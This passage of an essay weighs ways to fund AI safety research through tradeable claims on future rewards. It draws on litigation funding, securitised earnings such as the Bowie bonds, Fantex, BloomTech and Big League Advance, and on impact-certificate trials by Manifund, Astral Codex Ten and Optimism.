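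Research claims would probably be riskier than lawsuits because they have nothing like a settlement. A defendant who fears losing will often pay something to end the case, which gives the funder income while it waits for a big win. A foundation has no reason to pay for half a result. An investor who held 20 research claims, each with a one in ten chance of success, would have a 12% chance of getting nothing. If each successful project also had only a 50% chance of being paid, the chance of getting nothing would be 36%, and higher if the same foundation decided every case.

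### What courts do that retro funders don't

A court eventually has to decide a valid case if the plaintiff keeps it going, but a retro funder may never look at a project. This makes a research claim hard to value even when nothing has gone wrong. Suppose investors see a 50% chance that a foundation will buy a project in the next five years, with each year equally likely. If three years pass without word from the foundation, the chance that it will ever buy falls to 29%. The holders would have to mark down the claim without knowing whether the foundation had rejected the work or just been busy.

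Courts also explain their rulings. The YPF ruling rested on what Argentine law lets shareholders do, so the holders could see that arbitrators applying an investment treaty would decide a different question. A foundation that declines to buy a certificate may not give a reason, and other potential buyers then learn little from its refusal.

Lawsuit damages compensate an identifiable person for something that has happened, whereas an alignment researcher would want payment for a catastrophe that didn't happen. Two careful evaluators could agree on every fact about a method for detecting deception in AI models and still differ a hundredfold on how much risk it had removed. Judges of impact certificates have already disagreed about much simpler projects.

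Past lawsuits also give funders base rates. Burford can compare a new contract case with many old ones, though single cases vary a lot around even its average figures for trial wins and appeals. An investor in alignment research could list similar events: a paper comes out, another team repeats the result, an AI company adopts the method, and the method still works on models two generations later. But nobody knows how much each event should raise the price, because hardly any projects have gone from a first sale to a retrospective payment.

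A research claim also differs from the lawsuit because its buyer usually has to price work that the seller hasn't done yet. Argentina had already broken its promise when Burford bought the claim, and nothing Petersen did afterwards could change that. A claim on a finished paper would be closer to a lawsuit, and easier to value, but the researcher would get the money after they most needed it.

These comparisons make the YPF case rather discouraging. The claim had a written promise, a formula for damages, a public record and expensive lawyers on both sides, yet its value fell by 94% in six months. Investors in research would have less information. But they wouldn't need prices accurate to within 10%. If a claim costs $12,000, an investor mostly needs to know whether it is worth closer to $3,000 or $40,000.

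### Forecasts and AI appraisers

Expert reviews are too expensive for small claims, so a market would need a cheaper way to value them. Burford already uses machine learning and generative AI to help predict its returns, and lists the possible inaccuracy of these tools as a business risk.

Some evidence suggests that people can forecast research results. In several large projects, scientists repeated published experiments in psychology and economics while other researchers bet on which findings would hold up. Michael Gordon and colleagues pooled four of these projects in 2021 and found that the market prices pointed to the right outcome for 73% of 103 findings. But the bettors were judging finished papers, and they got a clear answer fairly soon.

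AI models have done well on a related task. In a 2024 study by Xiaoliang Luo and colleagues, language models and neuroscientists read two versions of a paper's abstract, one with the real result and one with an altered result, and had to pick the real one. The models were right 81% of the time on average and the neuroscientists 63%. Models have become far more capable since then. But neither test is much like predicting what a foundation will pay in four years for a piece of alignment research.

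Even a moderately accurate appraisal could change prices a lot. Suppose one project in ten will succeed, and an AI appraiser approves 80% of the projects that will succeed and 20% of those that won't. An approved project then has a 31% chance of success, and a rejected one has less than a 3% chance. On the terms used earlier, the price of a claim on a $500,000 prize would rise from $12,000 to about $37,000 if the appraiser approved the project, and fall to about $3,300 if it didn't. If the appraisal cost $50 instead of the $2,000 assumed earlier for an expert review, investors could afford it for every applicant.

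If both sides used the same appraiser, researchers would also have less of an advantage over investors. A model could read the code and experiment logs, including the failed runs, and give the investor a valuation without revealing the details to a possible competitor. But it couldn't detect runs the researcher had left out, or that the researcher was about to take another job.

The payer could use an AI appraiser too. A foundation might promise that in 2030 it will have a named panel of models score every registered project, and will divide a fixed sum according to the scores. This would fix the problem of a funder who never gets round to judging. Investors would then be forecasting the models' scores, and could partly test their forecasts by running current models on the same work.

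The foundation could check the models with a small random audit. If a full review by human experts costs $20,000, reviewing 100 projects would cost $2 million. Running a $50 appraisal on all 100 and a full review on ten would cost $205,000. If the experts found that the models had overvalued those ten by a third on average, the foundation could cut the other payments by a quarter, though this would be unfair to researchers whose work had been valued accurately.

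People will try harder to raise a score when more money depends on it. Researchers could try dozens of versions of a paper on a public model and submit whichever scored best, without improving the research. Keeping the models and instructions secret until judging day would make this harder, but it would also make the reward harder for investors to predict, which would lower the price they'd pay. A foundation also probably shouldn't rely on one company's AI to value research into that company's safety failures. Even a model that matched the auditors' scores perfectly could be wrong about which work had made people safer, because the auditors could be wrong.

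## Pooling and reselling the earnings of musicians, athletes and students

An investor with only rough valuations can still do well by buying many claims, because some of the errors cancel out. Earnings securitisation further reduces the need for careful valuation, because the final buyers of a bundle don't have to study the individual contracts. It worked for a famous musician's royalties, but has worked less well for the earnings of athletes and students.

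### How securitisation works

Suppose 100 safety researchers each want to sell a claim on a $500,000 prize in four years. As in the earlier example, each has a 10% chance of success, and there is a 50% chance that a funder will pay for successful work. Each claim therefore has a 5% chance of paying out.

An organiser first sets up a separate company, often called a special purpose vehicle, solely to hold the claims. The researchers sell their claims outright to this company. This protects investors if the organiser goes bankrupt, because the organiser's creditors can't take claims it doesn't own, but it doesn't protect them if the funder goes bankrupt.

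The vehicle pools the claims, so the money from all of them goes into one account. On average, five claims pay out and bring in $2.5 million. The vehicle divides the income into classes, or tranches, which are repaid in a fixed order. A senior tranche might receive the first $1 million, and a junior tranche everything after that. Investors buy the tranches, and the vehicle uses their money to pay the researchers.

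The senior investors get their full $1 million if at least two of the 100 claims pay out. If the claims are independent, the chance of that is 96%, high enough to interest cautious investors who would accept 7% a year instead of 20%. They would pay about $746,000 for the senior tranche, and junior investors who still wanted 20% would pay about $734,000 for theirs. The researchers would then receive $1.48 million in total, compared with $1.21 million if all the investors wanted 20%. But the junior tranche is riskier than the pool as a whole. If its buyers wanted 30%, the total would be only $1.28 million, and legal fees could easily use up the roughly $70,000 gain.

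### Independent and shared risks

These prices are based on the assumption that each claim has its own independent funder. Suppose instead that only one foundation might pay, and it has a 50% chance of buying every successful project and a 50% chance of buying none. Each claim still has a 5% chance of paying out, and the average income of the pool is still $2.5 million. But half the time the pool brings in nothing, and the senior investors lose everything along with the junior ones.

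| Who might pay | Chance that no claim pays out | Chance that the senior tranche gets its full $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 100 funders, one for each claim | 0.6% | 96% |
| Five funders, with 20 claims each | 5.5% | 88% |
| One funder for all 100 claims | 50% | 50% |

Even a pool of 10,000 claims on the same foundation would have a 50% chance of paying nothing. The middle row is optimistic for AI safety because it assumes that the five funders decide independently.

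The research projects themselves can also fail together. Thirty of the researchers might be developing ways to monitor an AI model by reading its written reasoning. If the next models stopped reasoning in readable text, all 30 projects would lose most of their value at once. Banks and rating agencies underestimated this kind of risk in American mortgage bonds before 2008. They treated defaults in different parts of the country as largely unrelated, and then house prices fell nearly everywhere.

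### Royalties from songs David Bowie had already recorded

The best-known securities backed by one person's earnings are the musician David Bowie's bonds. In 1997 the insurer Prudential bought $55 million of the ten-year bonds, which paid 7.9% interest, according to Slovaronline's dictionary entry *Bowie Bond*. Royalties from albums he had recorded before 1990, which he gave up for the life of the bonds, paid the interest and repaid the debt. Bowie used the money from the sale to buy old recordings of his music.

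Bowie's royalties came from songs people had been buying for decades, so Prudential didn't have to guess whether he would write another hit. He could have retired without reducing the royalties much. The interest rate was only about one and a half percentage points higher than what the US government was then paying to borrow for ten years.

Moody's first rated the bonds A3, a fairly safe grade. In 2004 it cut them to Baa3, one step above "junk". Record sales had been weak as people shared music online, and the credit of a company that supported the bonds had also worsened. The royalties still repaid the bonds on schedule in 2007, and the royalty rights went back to Bowie.

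Even a very good pool of songs had a shared risk. Having hundreds of songs protected Prudential if one went out of fashion, but file sharing reduced the income from all of them. The bonds avoided default because the royalties had been large and steady enough to leave room for a few bad years, a margin that a research claim with a one in twenty chance of paying anything does not have.

### Shares in athletes' careers

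Fantex, a company in San Francisco, paid active athletes a lump sum for a percentage of their future income, including endorsements and any later work as a coach or broadcaster. It then sold investors shares designed to track the value of each contract. Fortune (2015) reported that the athletes owed the percentage "in perpetuity".

The first deal failed before any shares were sold. Fantex planned to pay the American football player Arian Foster $10 million for 20% of his income, according to Fortune (2013), and registered 1,055,000 shares for the sale (Fantex, 2013). The Las Vegas Sun reported that Fantex called off the deal after Foster had a season-ending injury. If he had been injured a few months later, the shareholders would have borne the loss.

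Fantex made its first sale in April 2014, selling shares in another football player, Vernon Davis, at $10 each. Within a year they were trading at $8.10, while shares in Mohamed Sanu, a less famous player, had risen to $13. In July 2016 Fantex bought back shares in its first six athletes from its parent company and people connected with it. The prices in this table come from Fantex's *Form 10-Q* (2016), a quarterly report to the US securities regulator.

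| Athlete | Fantex paid | For this share of income | Buy-back price of a $10 share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vernon Davis | $4.0 million | 10% | $3.65 |
| EJ Manuel | $5.0 million | 10% | $2.14 |
| Mohamed Sanu | $1.6 million | 10% | $13.74 |
| Alshon Jeffery | $7.9 million | 13% | $9.48 |
| Michael Brockers | $3.4 million | 10% | $9.10 |
| Jack Mewhort | $2.5 million | 10% | $11.61 |

These insiders had paid $15.2 million for their shares and got back $12.5 million, a loss of 18% before dividends. The figures are only a rough guide to the contracts' value, because Fantex was dealing with its own parent rather than outside buyers. Still, the cheapest contract did best, and the second most expensive, with a quarterback who failed to win a starting place, did worst. Fantex found individual careers hard to price even with public records of similar players' earnings and career lengths.

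Pooling should have helped with this, but insiders bought 52% of the pooled units that Fantex sold in the same month. The units, which sold for a total of $59.3 million, combined the repurchased shares with interests in 14 more athletes, including baseball players and golfers. Fantex stopped buying contracts soon afterwards, saying it had trouble raising money from outsiders. By then it had spent about $69.5 million on 20 contracts, and people or companies connected with it had supplied 48% of the money.

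In the same quarter, a Fantex affiliate closed the only market where people could trade the shares. Fantex also planned to reduce its number of shareholders to fewer than 300 so that it could stop filing public reports. Investors who had expected to be able to sell their Davis shares at any time now had to find buyers privately, with less information to show those buyers.

The shareholders also lacked the protection of a separate vehicle. They owned stock in Fantex itself and had no direct claim on the athlete's payments, so they shared the risk that the company would fail. After two years, the board could convert their shares into Fantex's general stock at a price based on its own valuation, leaving someone who had invested in one football player with a stake in the whole startup.

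Fantex was also expensive to run. In the first nine months of 2016 its operating expenses were $3.0 million, while it collected $1.9 million from athletes. Most of the new contracts had only just started paying, so the balance would have improved. But a pool of 100 research claims worth $12,000 each would raise only $1.2 million, far too little to cover costs like those. It would need standard contracts, a tiny staff and probably a charity willing to do the administration.

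### Student contracts sold soon after signing

The organiser of a pool can influence how well its members do, and selling the pool gives the organiser less reason to help them. BloomTech, an online coding school once called Lambda School, signed more than 11,000 income share agreements between 2017 and 2023. Under the usual terms, graduates who earned over $50,000 a year in a related job paid 17% of their income for 24 months, up to a total of $30,000.

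BloomTech told students that it would make money only if they did, but it sold many of their agreements to investors soon after they signed. The agreements typically sold for $7,000 to $10,000 each, according to the *Consent Order* (2024) from the CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator. The school earned far more from these sales than from graduates' payments on the agreements it kept. BloomTech neither admitted nor denied the CFPB's findings.

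The CFPB found that former students who completed their payments had paid about $24,000 on average. Suppose half of all students pay that amount and the others pay nothing. An agreement is then worth $12,000 before discounting for time, and raising the job placement rate from 50% to 60% would add $2,400 per student. A school that had already sold the agreement for $8,500 would get none of that increase. It would benefit only if investors noticed the improvement and paid more for the next intake's agreements.

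BloomTech acknowledged internally that it could become profitable by enrolling more people each month, even if it placed fewer than half of them in qualifying jobs. It publicly advertised placement rates of at least 71% but reported rates of about 50% to investors. For people who graduated in 2020, the rate in the first half of 2021 was around 30%.

The sales removed the advantage that income share agreements were supposed to have, but they didn't make BloomTech's incentives worse than those of a school that charges tuition in advance, which also gets paid whether or not its students find jobs. BloomTech might have exaggerated its results even without the sales, since it needed students to sign agreements before it had any to sell.

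The investors also had better figures than the students. A researcher who joins a pool should likewise worry that the organiser knows more about what their claim is worth, although with research claims it is usually the buyer who has to worry about what the seller knows. A training programme that had watched five intakes try to win prizes would have a much better idea of a claim's value than a researcher in their first week there.

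One remedy is for the organiser to keep part of the risk. *Modern Income-Share Agreements in Postsecondary Education* (Ritter and Webber, 2019) reports that investors in income share agreements more often pay the school only 50–75% of the funding at the start. The investors then collect students' payments until they have earned a set return, and the school gets any later payments.

Suppose investors pay a school $700,000 for 100 agreements and are entitled to the first $900,000 of payments. If half the students each pay $24,000, the total is $1.2 million and the school gets another $300,000. If only 40 students pay, the school gets $60,000, so it has a strong reason to place the other ten. But if the school expects only 30 to pay, all the money will go to the investors, even if it places a few more students.

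Ritter and Webber, in *The Emergence of Income Share Agreements*, warn that there is little or no causal evidence on how these agreements affect students, schools or investors. The argument that a school should keep a stake is sensible, but it doesn't establish how large the stake needs to be. A training programme for safety researchers would also have to decide how much to keep. If it sold all its claims on trainees' future rewards on the first day, it could make money by admitting more people and mentoring each of them less.

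### Baseball players who became rich

A pool of research claims would probably depend on a few large rewards. The closest existing business is Big League Advance, which pays young baseball players for a share of what they may later earn. It has signed more than 700 athletes since 2016, according to SanDiegoVille (2025). Players who never reach Major League Baseball owe nothing, according to the firm's lawyers at Cooley (2025), so the firm has to recover its payments to them from the players who do.

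In 2017 Big League Advance paid Fernando Tatis Jr., then a teenager in the minor leagues, $2 million for 10% of his future major-league earnings. The next year he told a reporter that the money had let him afford better training, housing and food. In 2021 he signed a 14-year, $340 million contract with the San Diego Padres, 10% of which is $34 million, or 17 times what the firm had paid him.

Tatis stopped paying in 2024. The firm took him to arbitration, and in June 2025 he sued to cancel the agreement, arguing that it was an illegal loan (AP, *Tatis sues Big League Advance to get out of future earnings deal*). The arbitrator awarded the firm about $3.7 million, including interest and legal fees. In 2026 a California judge upheld the award because Tatis had raised his objections too late (Front Office Sports, *Padres Star Fernando Tatis on Hook for Millions After Legal Setback*, 2026). His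 lawyer said an appeal was likely.

Francisco Mejía, a catcher who had taken $360,000 for 10% of his earnings, had objected earlier. He sued the firm in 2018 and later dropped the case. It matters whose contracts are disputed, even if two public disputes among 700 contracts may seem few.

Suppose a firm pays 100 players $500,000 each. Ninety never reach the major leagues and pay nothing, nine pay back $2 million each, and one star pays $34 million. The firm collects $52 million on the $50 million it spent. If the star refuses to pay, the firm collects only $18 million from the other 99 contracts and loses $32 million, however well it chose the players.

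The star is also the player most likely to challenge the contract. Someone who owes $34 million can afford good lawyers and has a lot to gain by hiring them, and by then the original payment looks small. Capping each player's total payments would make the deal seem fairer, but it would also make the pool unviable. If no player had to pay more than five times what he had received, the star would owe $2.5 million and the firm would collect only $20.5 million in total.

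Research claims could avoid part of this problem. Baseball clubs pay the player, who then has to hand over the firm's share. A foundation could split the reward and send the investors' part directly to the vehicle, so the researcher could not withhold it. The foundation would have to agree to this when the researcher sold the claim, and some foundations would dislike sending charitable money to investors.

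### What a pool of safety researchers would have

Bowie's bonds had several advantages that at least some of the other deals lacked. The asset already existed and had a long record, its income was easy to measure, and the money ultimately came from a great many people who decided separately.

| Pool | Asset already exists | Income easy to measure | Long record | Many independent payers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
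| Bowie's royalties | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, though through a few music companies |
| Fantex's athletes | No | Yes | Yes, for similar athletes | Partly: teams and sponsors |
| BloomTech's students | No | Mostly | No | Yes: many employers |
| Big League Advance's players | No | Yes | Yes, for similar players | Partly: 30 clubs |
| Claims on safety research | Only for finished work | Yes, if someone pays | No | No |

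Four cases are too few to prove which of these matters most. Fantex could measure its athletes' income and had plenty of data on similar athletes, but outside demand for its shares was still too low. BloomTech had no long record but still found buyers, perhaps because investors expected about half the students to pay something. Claims on future research rewards have neither a good record nor a high chance of payment.

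Finished research is the closest equivalent to Bowie's songs. An experienced researcher might have ten completed papers, each with a 10% chance of earning a $200,000 reward in four years. An investor seeking a 20% annual return would pay about $96,000 for all ten claims, enough to support the researcher for much of a year while they worked on something new. The investor could read the papers first, and the return wouldn't depend on how hard the researcher worked afterwards. But one foundation might reject all ten papers, and the arrangement wouldn't help a newcomer with no finished papers.

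A pool of claims on all of the researchers' income would look better to investors, because the salaries would come from a mix of AI companies, universities and nonprofits, and investors could check the amounts. However, the pool would earn the most if its members left independent research for AI companies. On the earlier figures, a company job would more than quadruple what each claim brings in. An organiser with a stake in the pool would therefore have reason to push people towards the highest salary, whether or not the job had anything to do with safety. A crash in AI company budgets would also hurt most of the members at once.

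Foundations could help build the missing record by publishing which projects they considered, what they paid and how long they took. Ritter and Webber note that designers of income share agreements need the full range of past earnings, because an average leaves out much of the detail. The full range would matter even more for research. An investor would learn little from an average payout of $25,000 per claim if 95 of every 100 claims had paid nothing.

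A binding promise to pay would make more difference to a pool than to a single claim. In the example with one foundation, a promise to buy every successful project would double the price of each claim. The promise would also raise the senior tranche's chance of full payment from 50% to almost 100%, because the only remaining risk would be research failure, which is separate for each project. Investors who had wanted 20% a year might then accept 7%, and the tranche's price would more than triple, from about $241,000 to $763,000.

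Donors could also run a pool without seeking a profit. Ritter and Webber describe "evergreen" funds, which use philanthropic money and aim to recover just enough from one group of students to pay for the next. A research fund could be useful even if it recovered less. If it started with $1 million and got back 60 cents of every dollar it spent, it could eventually pay for $2.5 million of research by reinvesting what it recovered. But this would take many rounds, and the fund could end if the main foundation bought nothing in just one of them.

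## What the impact certificate experiments found

An impact certificate relies on a donor who pays for work that is already finished, whereas music fans, sports teams and employers pay because they want something in return. A few trials since 2015 give the best evidence on whether investors will fund work in the hope that such a donor pays later. The trials with investors were tiny, though, and the programme with a large budget paid projects directly.

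### From certificates to retroactive funding

Paul Christiano described certificates of impact in 2014. The next year he and Katja Grace tried half of the idea on a small budget, inviting people to sell them credit for good work already done. No investors took part, so the sellers had to support themselves some other way while doing the work.

In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain network Ethereum, and Optimism, a company that builds on Ethereum, proposed something similar for software that anyone can use for free. Matuschak explains in *Retroactive public goods funding* that a "Results Oracle" would commit to rewarding projects that had proved useful. Experts could choose the winners, or the oracle could issue a token for each project and promise to buy it at a minimum price.

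Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, pointed out in 2022 that a funder could announce such payments without any tokens or certificates. But he wanted to test the version with investors, and Manifund built the website for it.

### The 2023 forecasting trial

Alexander promised to spend between $20,000 and $40,000 buying the results of projects related to forecasting. Investors funded 18 such projects. Six months later, five judges, including Alexander, valued each project, and Alexander offered to buy all its certificates at the median valuation.

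The medians totaled $21,125, and 17 of the 18 projects lost money for their investors. Alexander and Austin Chen, who runs Manifund, then raised their offers for two projects they especially liked, which added $10,000 and brought the number of profitable projects to three. Astral Codex Ten's *Impact Market Mini-Grants Results* (2023) compares this share with the about 35% of venture capital investments that are profitable.

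The table shows four of the projects that the judges rated highest. Alexander and Chen had raised the offers for the second and third.

| Project | Value of the whole project when investors bought | Final offer |
|---|---|---|
| Classes on reasoning at the University of Maryland | $300 | $7,500 |
| OPTIC, a forecasting tournament for students | About $5,000 | $9,200 |
| Manifolio, a tool that works out how much to bet | About $5,300 | $9,200 |
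| A study of forecasts of long-term effects | About $3,000 | $2,000 |

Investors had paid $33,220 and lost at least 19% of it. The final offers came to $31,125, but part of that was due to founders who still owned some of the certificates. The founders of OPTIC and Manifolio alone were due about $4,300, so the investors could get at most $26,800. One investor made a $7,200 profit on the Maryland classes, while the other investors together lost at least 41%.

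The investors had little chance of doing better as a group. The prices they paid valued the 18 projects at about $45,000 in total, so they needed final payments of roughly that much to break even. Alexander had said in advance that the payments would total at most $40,000. He suggested that some investors may really have been making donations.

He was also unsure how much profit he wanted the investors to make. If he had paid them much more than they put in, he would have felt "ripped off". That is understandable for someone spending charitable money, but investors who want a profit won't keep funding projects for a buyer who only returns their costs.

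### Where investors and judges disagreed

The founder of the most profitable project, Max Morawski, received none of its $7,500 reward because an investor, Benjamin Cosman, had bought all the certificates for $300. Morawski had planned to teach workshops on rationality and effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the best ways of helping others. He expected about ten students and got 60. If he had sold half the certificates at the same price, he would have raised $150 at the start and received $3,750 later. Alexander regretted this and invited Morawski to request reimbursement for some of his other expenses.

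The $7,500 was a compromise. Alexander roughly estimated a value of $100,000, assuming that a few of the students would commit to the movement and then give away a tenth of their income or do useful work. He didn't use that figure, partly because the same reasoning would make every grant for recruiting people look far better than any other kind. Most of the judges chose something between $5,000 and $10,000. A retro funder for a safety training programme would face the same choice between counting the people trained and guessing what they will do over a career.

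Investors put the most money, $8,000, into a project to subsidise real-money markets on the prediction site Polymarket. The organisers did what they had promised, but the judges couldn't see what these markets added to the many Polymarket already had. Almost a quarter of the investors' money therefore went to something the final buyer hadn't wanted.

The founder of the Base Rate Times, a website that presents prediction markets like a newspaper, valued it at $20,000, and nobody invested. The founder, Marcel, built it with his own money, and the judges later valued it at $6,000, which would have made it one of the most valuable projects in the trial. The investors were right about the price, since buying at $20,000 would have lost them 70%. But a grantmaker could have funded the site without agreeing with Marcel about its value. If it cost $3,000 to build, for example, a $3,000 grant would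 have been enough. An investor who put in the same $3,000 at Marcel's valuation would have received 15% of the project, later worth $900.

The judges disagreed most about Devansh Mehta, who was building an impact market for investigative journalism in India. The median valuation was $1,000, but Marcus Abramovitch, one of the five judges, valued the work at $50,000, more than twice what the other judges gave all 18 projects combined. He thought it could eventually be worth millions or nothing. Alexander found the plan confusing and doubted that it would succeed.

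If the other four judges had all said $1,000, the mean would have been $10,800. Using the median stops one overenthusiastic judge, or one friend of the founder, from deciding the price. But it also gives a project almost nothing for a large possible benefit that only one judge in five recognises. Investors who expect this will avoid such projects, probably including some original alignment research.

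Part of the trouble was that Mehta hadn't finished the project. Alexander had hoped that certificates would "free us from having to play prophet", but the judges still had to predict whether it would work. He therefore let Mehta and the main investor either take the $1,000 or wait until the project had gone as far as it could, then receive up to $10,000 if it had succeeded and nothing if it had failed. Ignoring the delay, waiting made sense if they saw more than a 10% chance of getting the full amount. Alexander doesn't appear to have published their choice.

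Alexander gave the trial four out of ten. Everyone had followed the rules, no one had found a loophole, and some good projects had received money. But he and Chen had doubts about the investors' choices, which mattered because the market was meant to find projects that the final buyers would like. Chen gave the trial six in a reply on Astral Codex Ten. Manifund raised that to seven in its review of 2023, but said the projects were probably not quite as good as those from Alexander's earlier round of ordinary grants. It couldn't tell whether the certificates or the smaller budget had caused the difference.

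The trial shows how much a market's results depend on investors knowing what the judges want. Alexander's readers misjudged his tastes even though he had written about forecasting for years. The trial had 18 projects, ran for six months and relied mostly on amateur investors, so it can't show that markets choose badly in general.

### Changes to the design

Chen thought more frequent judging would help. Manifund tried it between late 2023 and early 2024 in a market for projects to benefit users of Manifold, a prediction market site Chen had co-founded. Judges made an offer for each project every month for three months, and the owners refused every offer until the last. Each offer covered only the work done so far, so an owner who expected to do more had good reason to wait.

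The judges also grew tired of the job. Fewer people from Manifold took part each month, and the last set of valuations was a month late. Manifund concluded in its review of early 2024 that evaluation "takes a long time and isn't that fun". A foundation buying alignment research would have to pay evaluators, who would need much more expertise than someone judging a small web tool.

Manifund also tried to encourage resale. In earlier rounds, holders had to find their own buyers, and there was very little trading after the first sale. Manifund therefore added an automated market maker, software that always offers to buy or sell at a price that moves with demand. People traded more, but prices were too high, partly because people who thought a project was overvalued couldn't bet against it unless they already owned certificates to sell. The software also needed a starting stock of cash and certificates,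 and supplying it pushed up the opening prices.

Manifund paid about $16,000 to 12 projects. The best projects had received no money from investors at the start, so Manifund concluded that a simple prize would have worked just as well. It also tried certificates in an essay contest with ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, but the contest attracted no investors and the certificates confused the writers.

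### The trials closest to AI safety

The first market to deal directly with AI risk was attached to Open Philanthropy's 2023 essay contest. Despite the large prizes, authors offered certificates for only five essays. None of the five won, so anyone who bought a share in them got no prize money. Manifund rated the experiment two out of ten and did not report how much people had invested.

Manifund had to contact the authors itself, and most declined. Some may have declined because they were confident of winning, which would be adverse selection, but many probably just didn't want the trouble. The market also came too late to fund any research, since the essays were already finished.

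ACX Grants 2024 was a better test, since investors could fund work before it was done. Alexander first gave $1.35 million directly to 33 projects. Applicants he had turned down could then offer certificates to the public. About 140 had qualified and said they were interested, but only 44 had completed the paperwork when the market opened. Twelve eventually reached their minimum funding, raising about $50,000 in total.

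About a third of this money came from a donor, Anton Makiievskyi, rather than from people looking for a return. When investors showed little interest, Manifund recruited 24 volunteers and gave each of them $500 of his money to invest. He added $5,000 for one volunteer who had written especially thoughtful comments. The volunteers gave founders useful feedback, and most enjoyed the work. But some found the auction very confusing, and some strongly disliked the idea of trying to make a profit from charity.

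Little of the money went to anything like alignment research. The funded projects included the first year of AI Safety Tokyo, according to Manifold's *Which ACX Grants 2024 impact certs will meet their minimum funding*. Manifund also names an online Turing test game, in which players guess whether they are talking to a person or an AI. Chen liked it partly because research on AI deception was becoming more important. Two other projects were less closely related to AI safety. One planned videos on several causes, including AI risk, and the other gave students in Bangalore copies of a Harry Potter fan novel that has drawn some readers into alignment research.

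Alexander had already picked the applications he liked best, so investors were choosing from the remainder. Manifund noticed that the obviously good projects were gone. This kind of selection would be hard to avoid in a safety market, since most researchers would rather have a grant than sell a share of their reward, and would try the foundations first.

### A price rule that left out the main case

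Five possible buyers had expressed interest in the 2024 certificates, and Manifund gave investors a rule for predicting what the buyers would pay. A buyer would divide the grant it would have made beforehand by the chance of success it would have given the project. In an example Manifund quotes from Alexander, a fund would have granted $20,000 to an AI safety conference with a 50% chance of going well. If the conference went well, the fund would pay $40,000 for the certificate.

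A reader tested the rule on a harder example, a $10 project that a funder thinks has a 1% chance of being worth $100 and is otherwise worth nothing. The funder expects $1 of value and refuses the grant. A more optimistic investor pays for the project, and it succeeds. Because the funder would have granted nothing, dividing that grant by the 1% chance of success still gives zero, so the investor would receive nothing under the rule. Someone suggested in reply that the funder should pay $100, but added that each funder would decide for itself.

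The market was mainly meant for cases where an investor and a funder disagreed. Alexander had rejected every one of these projects for a grant, and investors were supposed to profit by showing that he had been wrong. But the rule helped least in those cases, and worked best when the funder would have been willing to pay anyway.

The same reader also objected that a funder gains nothing by paying a project's full value afterwards. If a project costs $1 and is worth $10 to a funder, a $1 grant leaves the funder $9 better off. If the funder pays $10 afterwards instead, the investors and the founder keep that $9. Another commenter answered that funders had already had the chance to make the cheap grants, so few should be left. That was a reasonable defence of the 2024 market, but it wouldn't apply to a market that replaced grants altogether.

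Investors had another reason to be cautious. Alexander said on Astral Codex Ten that, to avoid requests for tiny payments, he wouldn't buy any certificate he valued at less than half its starting price. If a project started at $20,000 and turned out to be worth $9,000, he would pay nothing, and its investors would lose everything unless one of the other four funders bought the certificate.

By 2025 Alexander thought the price rule was "meaningless/underspecified". He had promised to judge the certificates by the same standards as new applications, but only finished projects have a record. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions For Future ACX Grants Rounds* considers asking expert evaluators what the results were worth, or disguising old projects as new proposals to see whether the evaluators would fund them, though Alexander couldn't see how to make the disguise work.

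In October 2025, he announced 42 new grants and wrote that he hadn't "gotten to the impact certificates yet" (Astral Codex Ten, *ACX Grants Results 2025*, 2025). Nearly three years after the market opened, neither he nor Manifund appears to have published any purchases or other results for investors. Investors bought their shares at prices that valued the 12 projects at about $200,000 in total, so they would need purchases of roughly that size to break even.

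Impact Markets, the startup that wanted to set up chains of retro funders, focused more on AI safety. Without retro funders, it turned to a ranking of safety projects, which it later called GiveWiki. Donors registered their gifts, and those who had backed successful projects early had more influence on the ranking. An unknown researcher could attract attention this way without selling anything. But donors who chose well earned only a reputation, so GiveWiki wasn't a test of whether investors could make a return. The startup doesn't seem to have published any retrospective purchases of safety research.

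Manifund's certificate funding was small compared with its ordinary grants, according to its own accounts. In 2023 it sent $45,000 to 34 projects through certificates, an average of about $1,300 each. That year it also sent $1.57 million to 27 technical AI safety projects, nearly all of it through people who had been given a budget by a donor. One of them, Evan Hubinger, gave $100,000 to a team whose leader he had mentored. He already knew the work well, and the team didn't have to agree on a valuation with him or find a future buyer.

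### Optimism's retroactive rounds

Optimism, a retro funder with plenty of money, ran seven rounds of payments for work that had already helped its network. It paid projects directly, mostly in its own digital token, OP. Because this required no investors, the rounds tested the judging and the final payer but not the market in claims.

In *Review of Optimism retro funding round 1*, Buterin (writing as vitalik.eth, 2021) describes how 22 people used quadratic voting to divide the first $1 million among 58 projects. The number of credits a voter uses on a project is the square of the number of votes they give it. A voter with 100 credits could give ten votes to one project or five votes to each of four. Voters can therefore show that they care strongly about one project, but they get fewer votes in total if they put all their credits on it.

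The later figures in this table come mainly from *RetroPGF/RF Evolution & Numbers*, a compilation by members of Optimism's community.

| Round | Paid out | Voters | How they decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 million | 22 | Quadratic voting |
| 2 | 10 million OP | 69 | Median of the voters' scores |
| 3 | 30 million OP | 146 | Median, with at least 17 votes per project |
| 4 | 10 million OP | 133 | Weights for measures of use |
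| 5 | 8 million OP | 111, including 27 guests | Ballots by category |
| 6 | 2.4 million OP | 178, including 76 guests | Ballots by category |
| 7 | 13.2 million OP | Not listed | Votes on scoring formulas |

The OP payments add up to about 74 million tokens. *A Social Choice Analysis of Optimism's Retroactive Project Funding* puts the first four rounds at more than $100 million, which implies an average of about $2 a token in those rounds.

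In the second round, all 195 nominees received something, according to Optimism (2023). The median award was 22,825 OP, or roughly $45,000 at that average price. Each voter supported about 40 projects. Funding every nominee was generous, but it also suggests that voters found it hard to say that a project had achieved nothing.

Many of the winners were surprised by what they got. Optimism's *RetroPGF2* takes this as a sign that the rewards hadn't yet begun to encourage new work, since people can't have been working for money they didn't expect. Later, more than 50 projects made their code public to apply for the fourth round, though Open Source Observer, a group that supplied data for the programme, wondered whether they would have done so anyway.

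As the rounds grew, the voters had too much to read. *Lessons learned from two years of Retroactive Public Goods Funding*, a review posted on Optimism's forum, concludes that the largest rounds became popularity contests and that a yearly round gave people feedback too slowly. In the fourth round, voters therefore stopped scoring projects one by one. Instead, they chose weights for 16 measures, and a formula applied the weights to about 200 projects (Cervone, 2024, *A deeper dive on the impact metrics for Optimism Retro Funding 4*). Suppose a voter gave 60% of the weight to users and 40% to fees. A project with 5% of the users and 1% of the fees would then get 3.4% of that voter's allocation.

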